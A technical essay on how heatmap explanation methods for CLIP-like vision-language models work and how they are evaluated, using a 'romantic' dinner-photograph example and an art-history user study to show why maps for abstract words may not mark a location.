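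A photograph with large parts blacked out looks unlike most of what CLIP trained on, so a change in score may partly be a reaction to the mask. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, avoid this by hiding patches inside the model. Their method, CCI, first sorts the patches into clusters with similar embeddings, seven in their illustration. In the dinner photograph, these might include the flame, the faces, the tablecloth and the dark room. For each cluster, CCI runs the model again while blocking all attention to the cluster's patches in every layer. If the score is $s$ for the full picture and $s_k$ without cluster $k$, every patch in the cluster gets the value

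$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

With seven clusters, this takes eight forward passes. CCI's maps are smoother than those of gradient methods because each cluster has a single value. But CCI forms the clusters before it uses the prompt, so if the couple's faces end up in the same cluster, they will have the same colour as each other whether the word is "romantic", "bored" or anything else. The division can also produce odd values when hiding some clusters raises the score. For example, if there were only two clusters, and hiding the candle lowered the score by 0.04 while hiding everything else raised it by 0.03, the weights would be 4 and −3.

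### Comparing each patch with the text

The simplest way to compute a heatmap is to convert each patch's final list of numbers into an embedding, as the model does for the class token, then compute the cosine similarity between that embedding and the text embedding. This needs one forward pass and no derivatives.

The results are poor because CLIP's loss uses only the embedding of the whole image, so the patches' final outputs don't have to match any caption. Raw patch-text maps tend to favour the background. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) attributed this to how CLIP pools the patches into one embedding, and they trained a version with different pooling.

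A year later, the team's paper *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different cause and a repair that needs no training. It found that patches on an object often attend most to patches outside it, so by the last layer, a patch on the candle may contain mostly information about the room. The maps also had bright spots in irrelevant places. Similar spots appeared when the prompt was an empty string, so the prompt's meaning couldn't have caused them.

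Their repair, CLIP Surgery, makes these changes when computing a map:

- **Attention.** A transformer normally computes attention by comparing each token's query with the other tokens' keys. CLIP Surgery compares their values instead, the same lists of numbers that attention passes on. Each patch then draws mainly on itself and on patches that resemble it.
- **A second path.** From the seventh layer on, the outputs of the new attention add up in a separate path, which omits the feed-forward part of each layer. The original path continues unchanged and supplies the inputs.
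- **Subtraction.** CLIP Surgery subtracts a weighted average of the patch's matches with all prompts in the set from its match with each one. If there is only one prompt, it subtracts the match with an empty string.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with a score contrast, the map's average value on the object minus its average value elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. The raw maps had a negative contrast in all 20 combinations of five CLIP models and four datasets. With ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with outlined regions, the new attention and second path raised the contrast from −16.7 to 31.2, and adding the subtraction raised it to 34.3. The second path is necessary because using the new attention in several layers without it made the model unstable and left the contrast at −7.7.

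The subtraction makes the map for one word depend on the other prompts. The map for "romantic" could look different when the other prompt is "candle" than when it is "bicycle", much as the softmax shares for the dinner photograph changed with the prompts.

Zhao and colleagues' more basic objection is that CLIP Surgery changes the model's structure, and that the patch information it displays doesn't necessarily contribute to the score. Li and colleagues correctly stress that they use CLIP's original weights without further training, but this doesn't answer the objection. A CLIP Surgery map is better evidence of what each patch resembles than of why the whole image got its score.

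### Maps of learned features

A sparse autoencoder can also produce heatmaps if it processes patches instead of whole images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one, PatchSAE, on the outputs for every patch and the class token from the eleventh of ViT-B/16's 12 layers. Each of PatchSAE's 49,152 features has one activation for each of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 image grid. Multiplying each patch's pixels by the feature's activation there leaves only the parts of the image where the feature is active.

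Computing a heatmap of where a feature is active requires only a forward pass through most of the model and the autoencoder's encoder. In two images of hens, one feature was active on the birds in both, while others were active on something yellow in one image or a net in the other. Another feature responded to the written word "MILK".

PatchSAE needs no prompt, but someone interested in "romantic" first has to find a feature that represents it. Lim and colleagues describe each feature by the images in which it is active on the most patches. This favours things that fill the frame, so a feature for candle flames might be described by pictures of altars with hundreds of candles. The researchers could not make sense of many of the rare, weakly active features whose images came from a wide range of categories.

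A PatchSAE map also doesn't show how much a region adds to the score for any word, because later attention layers may give little weight to a patch where the feature is active. Measuring that contribution requires a steering experiment.

### Scoring maps by their overlap with objects

The most common test compares a heatmap with an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object. One first turns the map into a region, for example by keeping every point above half of the maximum. The overlap is the area that the region and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

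$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{region} \cap \text{outline}|}{|\text{region} \cup \text{outline}|}$$

For their box test on COCO and PartImageNet, Chen and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected bright area of the heatmap and counted it as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box was at least 0.5. On ImageNet-v2, they averaged the results for IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Most ImageNet-v2 photographs show a single object near the centre, so a fixed blob in the middle of every picture scores 52.5 per cent. Grad-CAM scores lower, at 38.9 per cent, and ScoreCAM only slightly higher, at 57.8 per cent.

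LeGrad had the highest overlap score with both models. With ViT-B/16 on OpenImagesV7, whose validation set has 5,827 kinds of label, it reached 48.4 per cent, compared with 9.4 for the next-best method and 8.7 for Grad-CAM. With SigLIP, LeGrad's score was lower, at 25.4 per cent, but still well above Grad-CAM, which came second with 7.0.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and outlined ImageNet pictures, Bousselham and colleagues report an overlap of 44.5 per cent, Li and colleagues 28.6 and Zhao and colleagues 12.5. The papers used different subsets of the pictures, and at least two used different layers. A new method's lead over Grad-CAM therefore depends partly on how its developers set up Grad-CAM.

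For a word that names no object, overlap is undefined because there is no outline to put in the formula. The map in the four-region example colours only the candle. If it were a map for "romantic", one person might outline the candle, another the candle and both faces, and a third the whole picture. If the regions are equal in size, the same map would score 1, one third or one quarter, depending on whose outline is used. These scores would measure agreement with a particular person's choice, not localisation. Researchers have studied such agreement in its own right with artworks.

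High overlap can also be misleading for ordinary objects. Agarwal and colleagues describe a photograph that CLIP correctly labelled "water ouzel", a kind of bird, by relying on the surrounding water. A heatmap that covered the bird would score higher than one that covered the water, even though the second would correctly show what CLIP used.

### Scoring maps by insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion tests measure faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap identifies the parts of an image that change the model's output. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels from the image, starting with those brightest on the heatmap, and record the model's accuracy after each step. In the insertion test, they start with an empty image and add pixels in the same order. Zhao and colleagues used 100 steps, each covering 0.5 per cent of the pixels, and averaged the accuracy over all steps.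 A good map gives a low deletion score, because accuracy collapses early, and a high insertion score.

The table combines their results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet photographs with those Agarwal and colleagues report for CCI. "Pointing" is the share of images in which the map's brightest point lies on the object. The deletion and insertion scores are for maps of the correct category.

| Method | Pointing | Overlap | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
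|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18% | 13% | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.011 |
| CLIP Surgery | 58% | 35% | 0.312 | 0.383 | 2.942 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89% | 29% | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.017 |
| CCI | | | 0.181 | 0.418 | |

CLIP Surgery beats Grad-ECLIP on overlap but does much worse on pointing and deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the entire object, which helps the heatmap cover the object but doesn't show which parts matter most. It also takes a long time to run, which is surprising for a method that doesn't use derivatives.

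LeGrad's results show an even larger gap between overlap and faithfulness. Bousselham and colleagues compared LeGrad with the patch contributions from Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition. When they removed the brightest regions first, the two methods had almost the same deletion score, 14.0 and 14.3 on a scale of 100, so they were about equally good at finding what the model relied on. But LeGrad's overlap with the outlines in OpenImagesV7 was about five times as high, at 48.4 per cent compared with 9.4 per cent.

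CCI has the best deletion and insertion scores in the table, but it should do well on the deletion test because of how it works. It finds important regions by hiding them and measuring the drop in the model's score, and the test removes regions and measures the drop in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' figures for the older methods match Zhao and colleagues' to the last digit, which suggests that Agarwal's team reused them. If so, the comparison is fair only if Zhao's team also replaced removed pixels with random noise, as Agarwal's did.

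Insertion and deletion tests don't need an outline, so they also work for "romantic". Published versions track accuracy at choosing a category or matching captions, but one could track the similarity score for "romantic" instead. If the score fell quickly as the flame and the lit faces disappeared, that would be good evidence that the association depends on them.

Another way to test a map without an outline is to see whether it helps people predict the model's output. Zhao and colleagues asked 34 participants which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a photograph. Participants were right 67.6 per cent of the time without heatmaps and 80.0 per cent with Grad-ECLIP's maps. The study used only ten photographs, and everyone answered without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would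 give about 0.066.

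## Why a heatmap for an abstract word may not show a location

An image has no correct region for "romantic" to compare a heatmap with, so viewers can easily assume the highlighted area is where the romance is. That assumption can be wrong even when the software works as intended.

### Rescaling can make a flat map look vivid

Before a patch-text similarity map appears on screen, the software usually stretches its values to fill the whole colour range. In the formula that Li and colleagues give for CLIP's raw maps, the last step turns the score $s_i$ of each patch into

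$$H_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in that picture. The table applies this to the dinner photograph, divided into four regions with invented scores.

| Region | "candle" | Rescaled | "romantic" | Rescaled | "romantic" on the scale for "candle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| candle | 0.30 | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.44 |
| woman's face | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
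| man's face | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| dark room | 0.14 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.31 |

For "romantic", the candle scores only 0.02 higher than the dark room, yet the candle gets the strongest colour and the room gets none. Every map has a 1 and a 0 unless all its scores are equal, even if the word has nothing to do with the picture. Putting both words on the same scale, as in the last column, shows that "romantic" fits all four regions about equally well. Printing the lowest and highest raw scores beside the map would also show this.

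When CLIP compares two prompts for a whole image, a gap of 0.02 between their scores can matter, because CLIP's scale of 100 turns it into odds of about 7 to 1. But CLIP's loss doesn't train patch scores, so it gives no standard for how large a difference between two patches must be to be meaningful.

Other display choices have side effects. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* describes maps for thousands of concepts at once. It divides each patch's scores by that patch's largest absolute score, subtracts the patch's average over all concepts, and sets negative values to zero. The division makes a patch that matches everything weakly look as strong as one that matches everything well. The other two steps remove a concept from any patch where it scores no higher than average, so the map depends on which other concepts are on the list. These maps also start as a 7 by 7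 grid of values, which the software blends into a smooth picture. At that resolution, the candle and a wine glass could share a single value, and any fine outline around the flame would come from the blending.

### Patches can hold information about the whole picture

Every layer of a vision transformer passes information between patches, so a patch's numbers only partly describe the part of the picture under it. People tend to overlook this when they read a heatmap. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case. In the largest version of DINOv2, about 2 per cent of patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches lay mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

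To find out what the high-norm patches contained, the team trained simple classifiers on the output of one patch at a time. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on the output of the class token.

| What the classifier had to predict | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patch's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
| type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
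| type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The high-norm patches held much less information about their own part of the image than ordinary patches did, and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model identifies patches with little useful content and reuses them to store and process global information. Ordinary patches also carry some information about the whole image. A single ordinary patch was enough to predict the correct ImageNet category 65.8 per cent of the time, though this is partly because many patches lie on the object.

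The team saw the same outliers in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. These outliers probably distort a heatmap for "romantic" more than one for "candle". A patch of dark wall that stores a summary of the dinner could match "romantic" well, because the word describes the dinner as a whole. A bright spot there would show where the model stores the information rather than which part of the picture it came from.

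In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed how arbitrary the location of these patches is. They traced the outliers in a 12-layer OpenCLIP model to about ten neurons. By copying those neurons' highest activations to chosen patches and setting their activations to zero everywhere else, they could move the outliers anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart. They could also move the outliers into an extra token that corresponds to no patch. The brightest spots then disappeared from the attention map, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 per cent. The model does need the outliers somewhere, because deleting the activations instead of moving them lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent.

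Such an extra token is called a register. Darcet and colleagues had trained models with registers from the start, which also removed the outliers. But cleaner maps don't always locate things better. In Jiang and colleagues' test on outlined ImageNet objects, a register raised the overlap between OpenCLIP's attention maps and the objects from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent but lowered the share of correctly classified pixels from 76.0 to 74.2 per cent. On a test of finding objects without labels, it made almost no difference to OpenCLIP (30.8 against 30.9 per cent), and Darcet and colleagues' trained registers made OpenCLIP slightly worse. The outliers therefore can't be the only reason CLIP's maps locate things badly.

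They can also be hard to spot. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments on more models and found patches that attracted a great deal of attention without having a high norm, which filtering by norm would miss. Choosing a small model doesn't avoid the problem either, since a base-size OpenCLIP had about as many high-norm patches as a much larger one, or more.

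CLIP's raw patch-text maps tend to be brighter on the background than on the object. In tests by Li and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16 showed the same pattern, with average score contrasts between −11 and −19 on the four datasets. CLIP may associate darkness with romance, but a raw map for "romantic" that lights up the dark room behind a couple is poor evidence for this, because a map for "candle" might well light up the room too.

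### Part of the score may belong to no single region

Suppose someone makes four versions of the dinner photograph and computes each one's score for "romantic". With neither the candle nor the couple, the score is 0.20. With either one alone, it is 0.21, and with both it is 0.26. Together they raise the score by 0.06, but each alone raises it by only 0.01. The remaining 0.04 depends on having both in the picture.

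A heatmap has one value per region, so it has no place for the 0.04 that appears only when the candle and the couple are both present. A method that adds regions to an empty picture assigns 0.01 to each, for a total of 0.02. A method that removes regions from the full picture assigns 0.05 to each, for a total of 0.10. Neither total matches the actual rise of 0.06.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, developed a method called FIXLIP that gives pairs their own values. It hides many random selections of patches and words, computes the similarity score each time, and fits the formula

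$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

to the results. Here $M$ is the set of patches and words left visible, $\hat{\nu}(M)$ is the predicted score, $e_i$ is the separate effect of one patch or word, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of a pair. If the prompt stays fixed and the picture has only two regions, the dinner gives $e_0 = 0.20$, $e_i = 0.01$ for each region and $e_{ij} = 0.04$ for the pair, which reproduces all four scores.

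With hundreds of patches, the fit can't be exact, so FIXLIP minimises the average squared error. Each patch or word stays visible with probability $p$, which the user chooses. A high $p$ keeps most of the picture intact, so fewer of the images given to the model are unlike those it was trained on. The fitted pair values are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after a game theory index that measures what players contribute to a coalition.

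One can convert the result back into an ordinary heatmap by giving each region the value

$$e_i + p \sum_{j \ne i} e_{ij}$$

For the candle this is $0.01 + 0.04p$, which is 0.022 when $p = 0.3$, 0.030 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.038 when $p = 0.7$. The photograph, the model and the word are the same in all three cases. A viewer could not tell from any of these maps that most of the candle's value depends on the couple.

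FIXLIP takes a lot of computation because a picture with 196 patches and a text with 30 tokens contain 25,425 pairs. By default, it fits only the pairs among the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual effects. It also saves time by encoding the masked images and masked texts separately, then comparing every image with every text.

To test whether pairs matter, Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one and wrote a caption naming one or more of the objects. They measured how much of an explanation's total strength linked words to the right pictures, and also counted negative links to the wrong pictures as correct. Grad-ECLIP, which gives one value per region, scored 0.68 when the caption named one object but only 0.28 when it named four, close to the 0.25 expected by chance. FIXLIP with $p = 0.7$ scored 0.83 and 0.85, respectively. The comparison is slightly unfair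 to Grad-ECLIP, since a user could compute a separate map for each word.

This test concerns links between words and patches, but the candle and the couple are two parts of the same image. Indirect evidence suggests that links within the image also matter. Another method, XCLIP, fits only the links between words and patches. It did better than FIXLIP on captions naming two or more objects, but much worse at ranking which parts of the input raise or lower the score. Baniecki and colleagues think the ranking was worse because XCLIP leaves out the separate effects of words and patches, as well as links within the image or text.

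A link can also be strong for an odd reason. In one photograph, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch with "dollar" written on it. FIXLIP's formula also has no terms for interactions beyond pairs. If the score for "romantic" rose only when the candle, the couple and the dark room were all present, the formula would have to spread that effect over pairs and single regions.

### A high score for something that isn't there

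Even for a concrete word, a high score doesn't guarantee that the thing it names is visible in the image. This is a problem for concept bottleneck models, which score an image for concepts such as "head" or "tail" and then choose a category from those scores alone. Many use CLIP to compute the scores. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether these scores depend on the concept being visible. They compared pictures in which a certain part is visible, pictures from the same category in which the part is out of view, and pictures from a category that lacks the part. The table gives the average similarity scores, multiplied by 100.

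| Pictures | Part visible | Same category, part not visible | Category without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the group of pictures without the visible part had a higher average score than the group with it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. On ImageNet, changing the category moved the score by more than 4 points, while the presence of the part moved it by 0.17. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination. They note that the pictures without the part include more close-ups, which tend to score higher, so the true failure rates may be lower.

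A dinner photograph with the candle just out of frame could likewise score high for "candle". If so, the rescaling step would still produce a bright spot somewhere in the picture.

Their remedy, CHILI, tries to split the score into a part that comes from the object and a part that comes from its context. It builds on Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of the image embedding, which gives every attention head its own map for a prompt. It then works as follows:

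1. Replace each value in a head's map with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it. This removes isolated spots, which CHILI treats as stored global information.
2. Compare the head's maps with outlines of concepts in a set of training pictures, and give the head a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that is higher the better they overlap.
3. Assign a share $w$ of the head's map to the object and $1 - w$ to the context.
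4. Add up each part over all heads and patches.

The object part was only a little better than the full score at detecting whether the concept was visible. The probability that a random picture showing the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.550 to 0.587 for monuments, from 0.485 to 0.533 for birds and from 0.495 to 0.596 for ImageNet. Concept bottleneck models that used only the object part lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset. Most of the hallucination evidently remains, and Kazmierczak and colleagues say that the separation is incomplete.

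CHILI can't determine what is object and what is context for "romantic", because nobody can supply the right outline. It would still produce an "object" part, as it does for any prompt, because its weights are tied to heads rather than words. For "romantic", that part would measure how much of the score comes from heads that are good at finding other things.

### What a heatmap can still show

A map for "romantic" can still be accurate. In the example with four versions of the photograph, adding the candle raises the score by 0.01 without the couple and by 0.05 with them. The average is 0.03, which is the value that the converted FIXLIP map gives the candle with $p = 0.5$. This correctly describes the candle's average effect on the score, whether or not "romantic" refers to the candle or anything else. That may be enough for someone who wants to know why a photo library returns this picture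 for "romantic".

Good maps do find regions that matter to the model. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the deletion test on matching COCO photographs with full captions. CLIP still ranked the right picture among its top five at an average rate of only 0.106 with CCI's maps, compared with 0.267 with Grad-ECLIP's. Captions describe whole scenes, so this test is closer to the case of "romantic" than tests with category names are. But COCO's captions mostly mention visible things, so the result may not fully apply to moods.

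A heatmap can also be correct when it highlights the background, as with the bird that CLIP recognised by the water around it. Agarwal and colleagues compared CCI's maps with outlines of the main object and attributed about 9 per cent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet to the background. If the dark room raises the score for "romantic", a faithful map should highlight the room.

The usual heatmaps are only a rough guide to how a model's score changes when several regions change at once. When Baniecki and colleagues hid random parts of images and captions, the scores that older methods predicted had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the actual scores.

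### Testing for localisation and association

Some heatmap methods mostly trace edges, whatever the model has learned. To detect this, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and comparing the new map with the old one. A map that barely changes can't be explaining what the model learned. Researchers can randomise each layer separately, keeping the others fixed, or randomise one layer after another until no trained weights are left. A second version of the test compares the model with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM insensitive to the model's weights and training data.

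*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed that verdict, arguing that the result depends on the images. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained model looked different from its maps for a random model. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore work on another.

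Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion after running it on a new transformer. The maps changed a lot, which the paper took to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a map for "romantic" could pass as easily as one for "candle", so the test can identify a useless map but can't show whether a map locates the concept or highlights things associated with it. For a contrastive model, one could also randomise only the text encoder. If the map for "romantic" stayed the same, the word would have had no influence on it.

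A simpler check is to compute maps of the same picture for unrelated words and show them all on one colour scale. For the dinner picture, these might be "romantic", "candle", "invoice" and an empty string. Li and colleagues found bright spots even with an empty string, so the maps will probably have a lot in common. Any features that the "romantic" map shares with the "invoice" map are not evidence about romance.

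Heatmaps can work better for visible features. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* used photographs of birds to compare maps for a feature the bird has, such as the blue-grey body of an indigo bunting, with maps for one it lacks, such as a red face. The maps for present features fell on the bird, while those for absent features barely overlapped it. A difference between maps is harder to interpret for an abstract word. The map for "romantic" should differ from the map for "invoice" even if the model merely associates "romantic" with candles. If the "romantic" map is nearly identical to the one for "candle", that association is the likelier explanation for the difference.

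Masking a region tests its effect directly. Looking for combinations requires hiding the candle, the couple, and both together, because hiding only one at a time would miss the shared 0.04. Hiding a piece of tablecloth of the same size also helps show how much of the drop comes from the mask itself.

A heatmap or mask cannot distinguish between two properties of the same region. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which every five was red and every eight was green. A heatmap would highlight the digit whether the classifier used its shape or its colour. The team transplanted part of the classifier into CLIP, compared the scores of captions about shape with those of captions about colour, and found that the classifier relied mainly on colour. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the flame in the dinner photograph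 does not show whether the flame's shape or its warm colour raises the score for "romantic".

Editing the picture can separate such properties, for example by turning the flame blue and leaving everything else unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to make 33,000 pictures of objects from 33 ImageNet categories in front of 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy was 24 percentage points lower on average than on the original photographs. It hardly fell for some categories but dropped by more than 50 points for others. Flaws introduced by the editing may explain part of the drop, so a fair comparison would also include pictures edited to have a background much like the original.

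Replacing the candle with a vase of roses would be a more informative test of whether "romantic" has a location than moving the candle across the table. Moving it wouldn't settle the question, because the bright spot could follow the candle for both "candle" and "romantic". With the roses in its place, the score for "candle" should fall, though concept hallucination might make the drop smaller. If the score for "romantic" stayed high, the candle was one of several things that can raise it, and the original heatmap showed a cause of the score rather than something the word names.

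## Whether heatmaps match the regions people choose in artworks

When there is no correct outline for a word, researchers can ask people to mark the part of a picture they connect with it, then compare those marks with a heatmap. Stefanie Schneider did this with paintings in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*. She first tested how well seven heatmap methods find things with an outline, such as beards and angels. She then asked people to judge the same methods on 14 words, including "lustful".

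### Finding beards, angels and saints

The seven methods were CLIP Surgery, LeGrad, ScoreCAM, gScoreCAM, Grad-CAM and its variants Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. Schneider ran them on CLIP without training it further, using two art collections in which annotators had drawn boxes around figures and objects. ArtDL has 808 pictures with boxes and 59 classes, which cover saints and attributes such as the lily. IconArt has 1,037 pictures with boxes and 10 classes, including "angel" and "Crucifixion of Jesus".

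Her measure, box accuracy, is the share of cases that pass a box test like the one Chen and colleagues used:

$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(b_n(\tau), B_n) \ge \delta\big]$$

Here $B_n$ is the annotated box and $b_n(\tau)$ is the box drawn from the heatmap at brightness threshold $\tau$. The bracket is 1 if the boxes overlap by at least $\delta$ and 0 otherwise.

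The threshold $\tau$ matters a lot, and a value that suits one method can work badly for another. Schneider therefore tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9 and reported each method's best result. This makes the comparison fairer, but finding the best threshold requires the annotated boxes. Accuracy will probably be lower on an unannotated collection, and for "romantic" there would be no boxes to tune the threshold on.

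The table gives box accuracy for four of the methods at an overlap of 0.30.

| Method | ArtDL, all | ArtDL, small | ArtDL, large | IconArt, all | IconArt, small | IconArt, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3% | 20.7% | 74.9% | 28.8% | 8.6% | 66.2% |
| LeGrad | 43.8% | 17.8% | 70.4% | 27.2% | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| ScoreCAM | 35.6% | 6.7% | 64.6% | 24.1% | 4.3% | 62.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8% | 10.6% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 25.1% |

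"Small" means at most 1 per cent of the picture's area. The candle flame in the dinner photograph would be well below that. Coarse maps are probably part of the problem. RN50x16, which every method here except LeGrad uses, produces a 12 by 12 grid, so each cell covers 0.7 per cent of the picture.

The figures for large objects are somewhat inflated, because at an overlap threshold of 0.30 a box around the entire painting would count as correct for anything that fills at least 30 per cent of it. At a threshold of 0.50, CLIP Surgery's accuracy for large objects falls to 53.0 per cent on ArtDL and 40.7 per cent on IconArt, and its overall accuracy falls to 30.2 and 14.8 per cent respectively.

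Paintings are only part of the difficulty, since scores are also low on photographs. At the same overlap of 0.50, ScoreCAM reached 16.7 per cent on ArtDL and 10.4 per cent on IconArt, while Chen and colleagues had measured 20.4 per cent with the same model on COCO's everyday photographs. The comparison is rough because the classes also differ. On bird photographs, a much easier test, *Concept Visualization* (Giulivi and Boracchi, 2024) reached 76.2 per cent with its own method and the same best-threshold rule.

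Schneider attributes IconArt's greater difficulty partly to object size, since 46 per cent of its annotated objects are small, compared with 19 per cent in ArtDL. But size can't explain the whole difference, because CLIP Surgery also found medium-sized objects about half as often in IconArt as in ArtDL (24.5 against 49.5 per cent).

Her other reason is that IconArt concentrates on historically charged motifs, such as the Crucifixion, which depend on context and narrative. This fits poorly with her own count of the boxes, in which Crucifixions make up 2.2 per cent, while beards, angels and nudity make up 59 per cent. Crowds of angels may be a simpler explanation, because the procedure draws only one box per map, which can't fit several figures.

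LeGrad ran on a different CLIP model, ViT-B/32, so CLIP Surgery's lead over it also cannot be attributed to the method alone. LeGrad did better on some classes. On ArtDL, it found the baby Jesus in 76.8 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent for CLIP Surgery.

### How 33 people ranked the heatmaps

The first test used only classes that an annotator could draw a box around. The second was an online survey in June and July 2025. Schneider chose seven artworks and two words for each. Participants saw an artwork and a word, and used the mouse to mark the regions they considered relevant. They then ranked the seven methods' heatmaps for that word by how well they matched the marked regions.

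The 33 participants were students at two German universities. Their average age was 42, and 62.5 per cent described their knowledge of art history as basic. They ranked CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM highest on average, with gScoreCAM close behind and the three Grad-CAM methods at the bottom. The box test gave broadly the same order.

To measure how far participants agreed on the order, Schneider used Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings cancel out completely. If $m$ people rank $n$ heatmaps, $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that heatmap $i$ receives and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums, then

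$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Suppose three people rank three heatmaps of the dinner photograph, with 1 as the best rank.

| Heatmap | Ranks for "candle" | Sum | Ranks for "romantic" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 5 |
| B | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 2, 1, 3 | 6 |
| C | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 |

The sums for "candle" are far apart and give a W of 0.78. For "romantic" they are nearly equal, and W is 0.11.

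The real values, from highest to lowest, were:

| Word | Artwork | W |
|---|---|---|
| flower | Monet, *Japanese Footbridge* | 0.83 |
| snake | von Stuck, *Adam and Eve* | 0.71 |
| left foot | Ingres, *Oedipus and the Sphinx* | 0.62 |
| thief | Antonello da Messina, *Calvary* | 0.59 |
| sheet music | van der Helst, *The Musician* | 0.58 |
| Virgin Mary | Botticelli, *The Lamentation* | 0.52 |
| bridge | Monet, *Japanese Footbridge* | 0.45 |
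| girdle | Christus, *A Goldsmith in his Shop* | 0.44 |
| convex mirror | Christus, *A Goldsmith in his Shop* | 0.39 |
| arm outstretched | von Stuck, *Adam and Eve* | 0.35 |
| John | Antonello da Messina, *Calvary* | 0.33 |
| sword | Botticelli, *The Lamentation* | 0.33 |
| Sphinx | Ingres, *Oedipus and the Sphinx* | 0.28 |
| lustful | van der Helst, *The Musician* | 0.13 |

The best comparison is between "lustful" and "sheet music", because the painting and methods are the same for both. W is 0.58 for the object, "sheet music", and 0.13 for the mood, "lustful". With 33 complete rankings, a W of 0.13 would mean an average correlation of only 0.10 between two people's rankings. That agreement is weak but probably not zero, because random rankings would give a W of about 0.03 and, by a standard significance test, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 0.13.

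Without "lustful", though, the list gives little support to the idea that agreement depends on how abstract a word is. A sword, a convex mirror and an outstretched arm are all concrete, yet their values are between 0.33 and 0.39. Schneider groups the Sphinx with "lustful" as diffuse or interpretive, but the Sphinx in Ingres's painting has a body that one could outline.

W measures agreement about the order of the seven heatmaps, not about where people made their marks. It would be low if everyone marked the same place for "lustful" and all seven maps missed it, because the rankings would then be close to arbitrary. It would also be low if people marked different places and each found a different map that fitted well, which would be a partial success for the heatmaps. The value of 0.13 is consistent with either case.

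### Ambiguous for people, or missing from the model

One of Schneider's two explanations for poor matches is that some concepts are ambiguous, so people disagree about where they are. Her examples show at least two reasons for this disagreement. One is that participants lack knowledge an art historian could supply. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, they often marked Mary Magdalene and another mourner as the Virgin Mary, and in the goldsmith's shop, they marked the woman's belt far more often than the red wedding girdle that hangs over the ledge. For "lustful", however, more training in art history wouldn't necessarily make people agree.

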